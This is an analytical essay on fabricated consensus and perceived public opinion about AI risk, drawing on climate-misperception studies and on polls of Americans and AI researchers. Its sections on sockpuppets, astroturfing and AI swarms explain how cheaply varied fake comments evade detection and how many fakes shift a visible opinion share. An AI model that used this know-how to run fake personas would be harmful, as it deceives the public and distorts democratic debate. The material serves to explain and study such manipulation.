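# Fabricated consensus and what people think others believe about AI risk

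## How people judge what others believe

Few people can judge for themselves whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The evidence is technical, specialists disagree about it, and the worst outcomes are in the future and may never happen. So people rely partly on what others seem to think, which they pick up from comment sections, polls in the news and the number of signatures on open letters. Someone with an interest in the outcome can fake all of these. A *fabricated consensus signal* is anything that looks like the independent opinion of many people but isn't, such as fake accounts, comments, signatures or survey answers. It can make the public look calmer or more alarmed about AI than it is.

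The influence of fabricated consensus depends on how people judge what others believe and how they use those judgments.

### Belief, guess and statement

A person's *own belief* (which researchers also call first-order belief) is what that person thinks about the matter itself. For AI risk, a good poll comes closest to measuring it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The headline used the 73% total, though being "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen is a fairly mild position.

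*Perceived opinion*, or second-order belief, is what a person thinks other people believe. If the same respondents guessed what share of Americans worry about human survival, their guesses would be perceived opinion, and could be well above or below 73%. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) measures perceived opinion about AI in general. In an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 each, participants consistently underestimated how much others liked AI, and this error lowered their own intention to adopt it. The samples are small and the outcome was intention to use AI, so the results are at most a hint about perceived opinion on AI risk.

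A *publicly stated opinion* is what a person says where others can hear it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed parts of the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon "is correct here".

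People can publicly state views that differ from their private ones, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented its blunt account of AI's dangers as what the people building the technology say in private and, more carefully, in public, though this is a journalist's impression and not a count. Preference falsification can hide worry, as when an employee plays down a danger to stay on good terms with a boss. It can also hide calm, if someone among alarmed colleagues finds it easier to agree with them.

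*Pluralistic ignorance* is a group's shared error about what its own members think. Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes one of the earliest demonstrations, which the psychologist Daniel Katz published with Floyd Allport in 1931. Most of the White fraternity members Katz surveyed said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed that most other members objected. The error can go in either direction. A 1972 study at Vassar College, then a liberal campus, found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were. The study attributed this to a loud and conspicuous minority of very liberal students and faculty.

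### Why the opinions of others matter

People pay attention to what others believe partly because opinions are evidence about the world. If a hundred engineers have each worked with an AI system and come away uneasy, an outsider who hears this learns something about the system. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus raised perceived consensus, which in turn improved people's beliefs about AI and raised their support for AI research. This indirect effect varied with people's confidence in scientists' collective ability. The messages were favourable to AI, so the experiments don't show whether messages about expert alarm would work equally well.

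Other people's opinions also affect the social consequences of speaking. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann built a theory of public opinion on this idea in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). She assumed that most people fear isolation more than error, and that they scan their surroundings with a "quasi-statistical organ" for signs of which views are gaining support. People who sense that their view is gaining support talk freely, and those who sense that it is losing support go quiet. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking.

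To test this, she asked West Germans, mostly in 1971 and 1972, to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would join in if the other passengers discussed a controversial topic. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany, 53% of those who welcomed the prospect wanted to talk about it, against 28% of those who saw it as a danger, even though more respondents feared it (388) than welcomed it (229). The gap appeared both among people interested in politics (67% against 43%) and among people who were not (34% against 16%). Age may explain some of the gap, because respondents under 30 were much more willing to talk than those over 60 and were plausibly also more favorable to socialism. She did not break these figures down by age.

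Her third hypothesis is the most relevant to fabricated consensus. She proposed that when people misjudge the distribution of opinion, they overestimate whichever view others display more in public, though she thought this still needed unequivocal confirmation. If she is right, a forger can make a view seem more common by adding fake public displays of it, without persuading anyone.

She also found exceptions to the spiral of silence. On two of her twelve topics, minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majority, and she interpreted these minorities as a hard core left over from a long struggle. Both ends of the AI debate probably have such a core.

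People tend to be slightly more willing to express a view when they think others support it. In *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived support for a view and willingness to express it. They consider this effect stronger and more robust than scholars had thought, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people. It was no weaker online than offline. The correlation was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect their daily lives. A family argument about AI and a relative's job is much closer to that situation than strangers' comments about human extinction are.

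The spiral can also reverse. In a *preference cascade*, public statements spread rapidly because each speaker makes it easier for others to say what they already thought. A hidden majority seems to be necessary for this but may not be sufficient. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents in which 80% privately opposed a policy. After group discussion, dissenting agents running on GPT-4o estimated the opposition at 49% on average, and these groups were unusually prone to cascade once the researchers revealed the true level of opposition. Groups running on Kimi-K2.7 conformed the most and never cascaded. These simulations are weak evidence about how human groups behave.

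### The cues, when they are genuine

People infer public opinion from a few signs because they cannot observe it directly. Each sign is less informative than it seems, even when no one has tampered with it.

- A comment shows that one person cared enough to write. It says little about the people who read on in silence, and Miller notes that a minority of politically extreme users produce most of the political content that people see on social media.
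- A like shows that someone agreed with a post, or enjoyed it, for as long as it takes to press a button.
- A poll is the one cue on this list whose makers set out to describe a whole population, and it does so only if chance decides who takes part. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, used five surveys that met this condition and left out polls that anyone can sign up for. One of those open polls found 20% of Americans under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust is a myth, where the Pew Research Center's random panel found 3%. Wording matters as well: 37% took the middle answer when Pew offered one on AI.
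- A signature shows that a named person endorses a text, usually one that somebody else wrote. A reader can check the name, which is most of its value. The list leaves out everyone who declined to sign.
- News coverage shows that an editor found a view worth reporting. Editors favour conflict, and the media tend to give minority views more than their share of airtime.
- A letter or call to an official shows that someone went to some trouble, so it is a better guide to how strongly people feel than to how many of them feel it.
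- A chatbot's answer about what people think reflects the text that went into the model and the choices of its developer. It may be quite good at reproducing common impressions. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models can predict what people around the world think others believe. But a model that reproduces the common guess will reproduce the common mistake too.

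### Why independence matters

Suppose people who look into some claim about AI get it right 60% of the time, and you start out undecided. If one of them says the claim is true, your odds should go from even to 3 to 2 in favour. If ten people look into it separately and all say it is true, each verdict multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to about 58 to 1. If nine of the ten only repeated the first, the odds should still be 3 to 2, because repetition adds no new evidence.

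Honest people's opinions are often not independent, because they read the same articles and trust the same experts. In an *information cascade*, people follow earlier statements and disregard their own evidence, so later statements add no information, even if nobody is lying.

How people formed their views hardly matters to someone who fears disapproval for speaking. A hundred real people who all copied their view from one podcast can each still disapprove. Fake people add no evidence about AI and can't shun anyone, so an observer who fails to spot them will overestimate both the evidence for a view and the social risk of disagreeing with it.

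### Forty fake comments

Suppose 100 real people comment on an article about AI risk, and 70 are worried while 30 are not. Somebody then adds 40 fake commenters, all unworried, and nobody detects them. Now 70 of the 140 visible commenters are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 70% to half even though nobody has changed their mind.

If *w* of *n* real commenters are worried, lowering the visible share of worried commenters to *s* takes *w*/*s* − *n* unworried fakes. With 70 worried commenters out of 100, it takes 70/0.5 − 100 = 40 fakes to lower the share to one half, and 110 to lower it to one third. The same arithmetic applies to someone who wants to play up the risk: if only 30 of the 100 were worried, 40 worried fakes would also produce an even split. Fakes shift the share less when they side with the existing majority. Adding 40 worried fakes to the original crowd raises the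 share from 70% to 79%, a shift of 9 points, compared with 20 points for 40 unworried fakes.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the even split discourages 14 of the 70 worried people from joining the next discussion, while everyone else returns. The visible worried share falls to 56 of 126, or 44%. Even if a moderator then removes every fake, the share is 56 of 86, or 65%, which is below the original 70% among real people even though none of them has changed their mind.

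Various operators could be running the forty accounts. A *sockpuppet* is an account that poses as an independent person while someone else runs it. *Astroturfing* (named after a brand of artificial grass) is a campaign that an organised interest runs or pays for and presents as spontaneous support from ordinary people. It may use sockpuppets or real people who do not mention who is paying them.

### What AI changes

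Before language models, the easy way to fake a crowd was to post one message many times, and a search for the repeated sentence would expose it. Writing forty different comments took a person an afternoon, and keeping forty characters consistent for a year took regular work. A model can write each comment with its own vocabulary, grievances and spelling mistakes for almost nothing. It can also maintain each character over time, so an account that argues about AI in November has a history of posts about football and a sick dog.

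In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe an *AI swarm* as many AI-run accounts that coordinate and adapt while posing as separate people. They write that one operator could run thousands of these accounts. Varying the wording across accounts helps a swarm avoid detection, because detectors generally look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

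Fake comments can mislead only the people who see them, though, and producing text cheaply does not guarantee an audience. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the human-run Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Convincing fakes also do harm by making people suspicious of genuine signals. The *liar's dividend* is the benefit someone gets from being able to dismiss a genuine signal as fake because people know that fakes exist. An AI company could dismiss the 70 worried commenters as bots even though they were real, and a campaigner for AI regulation could do the same to the 30 who were not worried.

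### Three effects to keep apart

*Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, with 6,273 American participants over several experiments, found that exposure to misinformation affects what people think others believe as well as what they believe themselves. Evidence of one effect is therefore no proof of another, and each case of fabrication raises three separate questions:

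1. Did it change perceived opinion, so that people now think more, or fewer, of the others are worried about AI?
2. Did it change their own belief about the risk?
3. Did it change what they are willing to say in public, whatever they believe?

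## Climate opinion and the underestimated majority

In the example of the forty fake comments, a forger made a worried majority look smaller than it was. Opinion on climate change shows a similar gap on a national scale between what people believe and what they think others believe, and this gap can arise without forgery. Researchers have measured it more thoroughly for climate change than for any other contested risk, and have argued over how much of it is real.

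### The American figures

For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to guess what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with polls that the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication published the same year. Those polls used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

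| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% |
| Solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43.4% |
| Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, offset by cuts in other taxes | 67% | 36.6% |
| Green New Deal (clean energy, jobs and training) | 66% | 37.9% |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 39.5% |

(The last row may contain a misprint. Its two figures differ by 26.5 points, but the paper's confidence interval for the difference runs from 21.9 to 23.2.)

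On each item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, and the average guess was that only a minority held a view that a clear majority actually held. For the carbon tax and for renewables on public land, the average guess was lower than actual support among Republicans alone. No state's residents came within 20 points of the actual level of policy support, and people guessed no better about their own state than about the country. Education made little difference, as people with a doctorate were off by 27 points and people who left school without a diploma by 28.

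### Other countries and future generations

The gap is smaller elsewhere. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked 3,653 people in 11 countries what share of their compatriots believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The average guess was lower than the result of a 2020 YouGov poll in every country, by 7.5 points in Indonesia (63.5% against 71%) and by 20.8 points in Brazil (67.2% against 88%). But it was above 62% in every country, so people knew that believers were a majority. They also overestimated the share who deny that the climate is changing at all, by 11 points in Mexico, where the true figure is 2%.

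Guesses about other people's willingness to sacrifice were further off. Using existing data from 55 countries, Geiger and colleagues found that people underestimated, by an average of 28 percentage points, the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of household income to fight climate change. The error ranged from 11 points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Americans also seem to underestimate each other's concern for future generations, which matters for any risk whose worst effects lie in the future. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked one sample of about 500 Americans how many generations ahead their moral concern extended, and asked another sample to guess the average. The actual average was 28 generations and the average guess was 21. When the question was how many generations society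 should consider in its decisions, the actual average was 17 and the average guess was 13. For government decisions, they were 16 and 13.

This evidence is weaker than the polls on climate policy. Answers could range from 0 to 50 and varied widely, so some answers near 50 probably pulled up the average. A respondent who pictured a typical American instead of estimating the mean would guess lower without misjudging other people.

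### Why people might guess too low

Researchers have proposed several causes, and most of them explain only a little.

*Projection* means taking one's own view as a guide to everyone else's, which produces what psychologists call a false consensus effect. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) reports a survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland. All groups underestimated how worried the public was, but the stronger pattern was that people tended to think others shared their own worry or lack of it. The American data show a similar pattern, with very conservative respondents guessing 33 points too low and very liberal ones 22 points too low. Projection can't explain the overall underestimate, though, because if every worried person guessed 100% and every unworried person guessed 0%, the average guess would be exactly right.

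*Selective exposure*, the tendency to see mostly the views of those around us, is a natural explanation for why farmers and city dwellers who rarely meet might misjudge each other's opinions. Sparkman and colleagues found that estimates of others' views were off by 25.5 points in the states that voted most heavily for Biden and by 28.1 points in those that voted most heavily for Trump. Estimates were about 2 points more accurate in states with many environmental protests than in states with few.

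Balanced news coverage can make opinion look evenly divided, because a programme that invites one guest from each side looks the same whether the split is 90 to 10 or 50 to 50. American news media have historically given climate change deniers a disproportionate share of the time. Viewers of conservative outlets guessed public opinion less accurately than other people. But regular consumers of every kind of news were off by 25 to 30 points, and the audience of small liberal outlets did worse than people who didn't follow them. These are correlations, and they may reflect who chooses each outlet rather than the effect of its coverage.

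*Vocal minorities* are the cause closest to Noelle-Neumann's theory, in which people overestimate how common a view is when its holders display it more. Geiger and colleagues tested this indirectly. They reasoned that climate sceptics would speak up more in "loose" cultures, which tolerate people who break norms, and that misperceptions would therefore be larger there. In a simple comparison, misperceptions were smaller in looser cultures. After adjusting for actual opinion, they were larger by about 3 points for each step on the looseness scale, but the uncertainty range included zero. Vocal minorities remain a plausible cause that nobody has properly tested on climate opinion.

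Perceptions may also lag behind recent changes in opinion. Still, where researchers have estimated how much a cause contributes, it usually accounts for a few points of a gap of 23 to 37 points.

### The pull towards 50

Much of the gap may come from how people guess percentages. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, examined guesses from 14 countries about the size of groups such as immigrants and Christians. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones. Americans guessed that over 20% of the population was LGBT when the true figure was nearer 3%. Prejudice and television, which commentators had blamed for such errors, don't explain why the same pattern appears for so many groups in so many countries.

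Landy and colleagues explain the curve by uncertainty. A person who isn't sure of a number sensibly blends their impression with what such numbers usually are. For shares of a population the natural middle is 50%, since every group of 20% leaves a remainder of 80%. People also seem to process proportions as odds. A simple version of the model is

log(guessed odds) = *w* × log(impression) + (1 − *w*) × log(starting odds),

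where *w* is the weight that people give to their own impression, which is also in odds.

Suppose 80% of people support a policy, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a respondent's impression from everyday life is exactly right. If the respondent is unsure, starts from even odds and gives the impression a weight of 0.29, the guessed odds are 4 to the power of 0.29, or about 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. A researcher would record a 20-point underestimate, although nothing had misled the respondent about public opinion. With the same weight, a respondent would guess about 30% when the true figure is 5%.

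Kevin Tiede and colleagues at the University of Erfurt tested this on climate itself, with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, as Milligan (2026) describes in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*. Participants underestimated support for popular policies and overestimated it for unpopular ones. When the researchers offered people the chance to donate 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF, 4% did, but participants guessed 23%. A theory that people underestimate how much others care can't explain that overestimate.

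The size of the gap also depends on how the "actual" share is measured. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, asked 2,801 Germans for their own views and their guesses about others' views in the same survey, and found no consistent underestimate. The typical guess was too high for a ban on new petrol and diesel cars (a guess of 33% against an actual 28%) and for a carbon tax (47% against 41%), and too low only for a tax on aviation fuel (53% against 60%). Wording made a large difference to the actual share. In an earlier poll, 90% of Germans agreed that human activity contributes to global warming, but only 65% in this survey agreed that it is the primary cause. Comparing guesses about one question with answers to a slightly different one can therefore create a gap of 25 points.

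### What survives the objection

Uncertainty can explain most of the underestimation in the 11-country result. People guessed majorities of 62 to 74% when the actual majorities were 71 to 88%, which is what people with accurate impressions would guess if they were uncertain.

The American result holds up better because the average guesses were below 50%, and a pull towards 50% can't turn a majority into a minority. With the illustrative weight of 0.29, that pull would lower the guesses to about 55% on four of the five items and 60% on public land. The actual guesses were 12 to 19 points lower than that.

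A defender of the objection could reply that people start from a figure below 50%, and Landy and colleagues note that people may think about minorities more often than majorities. With the same weight, that figure would have to be between about 26% and 34%. But someone who starts by assuming that three in ten Americans support a typical climate policy already holds most of the misperception. Whether people assume this about climate policy specifically or about every policy can't be settled from the climate surveys without comparison questions on other topics.

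The simplest form of the objection also doesn't apply to the study of future generations. The scale ran from 0 to 50, so a pull towards its middle, 25, would have raised the guesses about 16 and 17 generations, but people guessed 13.

Other evidence suggests a more modest error. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* had 7,191 people rate their own and others' support for EU climate goals on a five-point scale, rather than estimate percentages. For the less ambitious goals, people's own support averaged 3.83, and their estimate of others' support averaged 3.68. The main difference was in strength of support, with 28% completely supporting these goals but only 9% thinking that others did.

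Researchers also dispute whether the pull happens only when people fill in a survey. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) argues from experiments that people notice and remember members of a minority because they are rare, and so overcount them before anyone asks for a number. If the same holds for opinions, a few climate sceptics in a comment section would seem more numerous than they are.

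Americans probably underestimate how common concern about climate change is, though perhaps by only half the headline gap. For most other countries, the evidence of a real misperception is weak.

### Telling people the true figure

Geiger and colleagues tested whether correcting people's mistaken belief that they are in a minority on climate change has any effect. They reminded all participants of their own earlier guess about national opinion and gave half of them the true figure as well. Among people who accepted that humans contribute to climate change, the true figure raised willingness to express an opinion to strangers by 0.05 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range included zero. It made no difference to their willingness to change how they live, their desire for government action, or their confidence that their compatriots could prevent the harm. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians,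 the same message raised estimates of national opinion by 10.8 points, so people probably took in the figure even though it did little to change what they wanted.

Barnfield and colleagues got a similar result with a stronger message and a longer wait. They showed half of their German sample a page of poll results, all favourable to climate action. Two weeks later, this group's guesses about support for three specific policies and for dramatic government action were still 2 to 3 points higher than the other group's. Among people with the lowest initial guesses, the effect on guesses about support for the carbon tax was 8 points. The first group's own views on climate change and climate policy hardly changed. They became slightly more likely to expect parliament to act, but this faded within the two weeks.

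Accounts of Tiede's experiments differ on whether hearing that 68% of others were willing to donate made people more willing themselves. Milligan reports that it did, while the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* reports no increase in willingness. Milligan also reports that actual donations did not clearly change.

The best evidence that a correction can change behaviour comes from an experiment with real money and a representative sample of Americans, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2021). According to The Nation (2025), participants divided $450 between themselves and a charity that invests in renewable energy, and some first learned that 79% of people think citizens should try to fight the climate crisis. Participants had guessed 61%. Those who saw the true figure gave $16 more,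 about 7% on top of an average gift of roughly half the pot. The pull towards 50 would produce almost exactly this underestimate, but someone who says 61% out of uncertainty still learns something from a reliable 79%.

In these experiments, information about others fairly reliably changed people's perception of public opinion, but changed their own beliefs little or not at all. Its effect on willingness to speak was tiny in the experiments that measured it. Discouraging information may have a stronger effect than encouraging information. Barnfield and colleagues cite an American experiment in which participants who were falsely told that few others would act on climate change became less willing to act themselves, while news of a majority often had no effect.

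### What carries over to AI risk

The climate studies are most useful as a guide to measuring perceived opinion about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. With the weight used above, people with accurate impressions would guess about 57%. An average guess of 57% would therefore not be evidence of pluralistic ignorance, but an average of 40% would. Researchers should also ask people for their own views and their guesses about others' views in the same survey, with the same wording, and include some views that only a minority holds. The next section examines AI surveys that have begun to ask for such guesses.

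The climate case does not show whether people overestimate or underestimate concern about AI. If perceptions lag behind opinion, a recent rise in worry would lead people to underestimate it. But if loud voices shape perceptions, as at Vassar, and the loudest voices on AI are alarmed, people could overestimate it. Equal airtime for both sides misleads viewers about climate change because specialists broadly agree that humans are warming the planet, but a programme with one worried and one unworried AI researcher may give a fair picture because specialists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

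Information about others' opinions may change people's own beliefs about AI more than it changed their beliefs about climate. Yale has polled Americans on global warming for over a decade, and most people in the climate experiments had probably made up their minds long before they saw a poll result. Someone who has thought little about AI risk has fewer reasons of their own to weigh against what most people seem to think. This is a reason to expect both true and fabricated figures to have larger effects on beliefs about AI, but the climate experiments can't show how much larger.

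## What the public and AI researchers believe about AI risk, and what they think others believe

To show that people misjudge how many others worry about AI, researchers need to know how many actually do. Americans have answered many polls on this, but the results depend so heavily on the question that there is no single true figure to compare with people's guesses. Surveys of AI researchers are fewer and older. Surveys of what either group thinks other people believe are very rare.

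### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports six years of answers on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In the latest survey, conducted June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. In 2021 the figures were 37%, 45% and 18%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed within two points of 52% since.

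The Pew question covers every kind of concern, from lost jobs to fake photographs, but pollsters have also asked specifically about the end of humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. In that survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

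Several polls in September 2026 followed warnings from people inside the AI companies. On September 16, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. If both articles describe the same poll, the Common Dreams headline presented "moderate risk" as "fear". Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of the month, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

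National averages hide a recent political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a similar reversal on trust. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but by August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. People whose impressions of the two groups date from 2023 or 2024 would now misjudge both, even if they had never seen a fake account.

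### How far the wording moves the result

Polls on AI and human survival vary widely. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, describes a Politico poll that asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine developing AI and seeing signs that it could destroy humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That wording comes from a one-sentence public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

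| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | YouGov, 1,001 voters, July 2023 | 70% agree |
| Would you stop developing AI if you saw signs that it could destroy humanity? | Politico, September 2026 | 62% would stop |
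| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | YouGov, October 2025 | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Which concerns you more, people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 33% say autonomous agents |

These questions measure different things. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 5% could reasonably be concerned about it and call it a global priority, but wouldn't call it likely. The last question forces a choice, so people who are very worried about both dangers are counted under only one. The polls also come from different years, and the results depend on who is asked. Of 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered the "global priority" question in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

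Two polls on regulation are easier to compare because they overlapped in time. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed on June 18 and 19 supported regulating AI. The results are compatible despite the 21-point gap, because the Annenberg question had a middle answer. Another 22% said the government had done about the right amount, and people who are content with the current rules can also support regulation. The two Annenberg groups add up to 90%.

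Support for AI regulation is high under every wording. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules, found in *New Polling* that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, which is a higher bar.

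People's answers about whether AI will do good or harm depend much more on the wording of the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, with little change since March. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters think AI will be more helpful in future and 39% think it will be more harmful. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years and offered "equal" as an answer, and 39% chose negative, 18% positive and 35% equal. A forger could cite real polls to claim either that Americans are against AI or that they are evenly divided.

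Opinions on AI are also fairly changeable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, but the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64 (1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others). Careless answering explains some of this shifting. But in the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so some opinions about AI can change quickly.

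### What AI researchers worry about

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, found that no topic dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was outside the top ten at 3.4%. The alignment and control of AI came up in 4.0% of answers, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems in 2.0%, and a gradual loss of human agency in 1.0%. Some answers fell under several headings, so at most about one in ten researchers named any of these four concerns.

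Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction, and it does show that researchers think about other risks too. But asking researchers about their *biggest* worry doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Many people worry most about money or their health but still think a fire is likely enough to buy insurance.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is still the best source on how likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Random subsets were asked slightly different questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the third. Depending on the version, between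 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The 10% figure was for extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, while the 5% figure was for extinction caused by future AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control. The first outcome can't be more probable than the second, so the researchers' answers must depend partly on what the wording brought to mind. Members of the public may be far more sensitive to such cues. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, with much lower answers from those who first saw examples of low-probability events.

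Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that attention to speculative scenarios distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. That complaint is about priorities and would hold even if the survey's medians were exactly right. The larger problem now is the survey's age. People still quote the 2023 answers, although the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, mentions a further round in 2024 with results to follow.

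Researchers probably worry less than the public about extinction. A majority of Americans called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely, while the typical researcher in 2023 gave it a 5% or 10% chance. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a direct comparison from early 2023, in which 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rated the same 71 scenarios. The experts considered the apocalyptic scenarios highly unlikely, while the public was deeply concerned about them. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall verdicts about three times as strongly as expected risks did, and risks influenced the public's verdicts more than the experts'. The expert sample was small and came mostly from Germany and the Netherlands.

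The two groups differ less on everyday harms. Both samples in the German study saw serious danger in criminals misusing AI. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to do harm as their greater concern, and the London researchers' answers also centered on this. Privacy may be an exception. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm privacy, while only 4% of the London researchers mentioned it. But the researchers were answering an open question, which draws fewer mentions than a direct one.

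*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The statement that "most AI researchers aren't worried" therefore partly reflects the views of people who haven't studied the question. For this reason, researchers' lower estimates of AI risk don't settle how large the risk is.

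### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The best measurement of what AI researchers think their peers believe is now over four years old. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about 30 controversial statements, then guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree. They chose from five bands, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using the middle of each band. They analysed 327 respondents, about 5% of the researchers they were trying to describe.

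Of the respondents, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left them to define, should be a significant priority for the field. When they guessed how many of their colleagues agreed with the AGI statements, their guesses were also close to half, so researchers knew that their field was divided. 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and several others said they would have agreed with a milder comparison. Michael and colleagues don't list the catastrophe statement among the views that the field misjudged.

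They did find large errors elsewhere. The last column below shows roughly what well-informed but unsure people would guess if their guesses were pulled towards 50% as in the climate studies, using the same illustrative weight of 0.29.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess | Expected from uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | 39% |
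| The field should draw more on neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% | 61% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 64% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | 50% |

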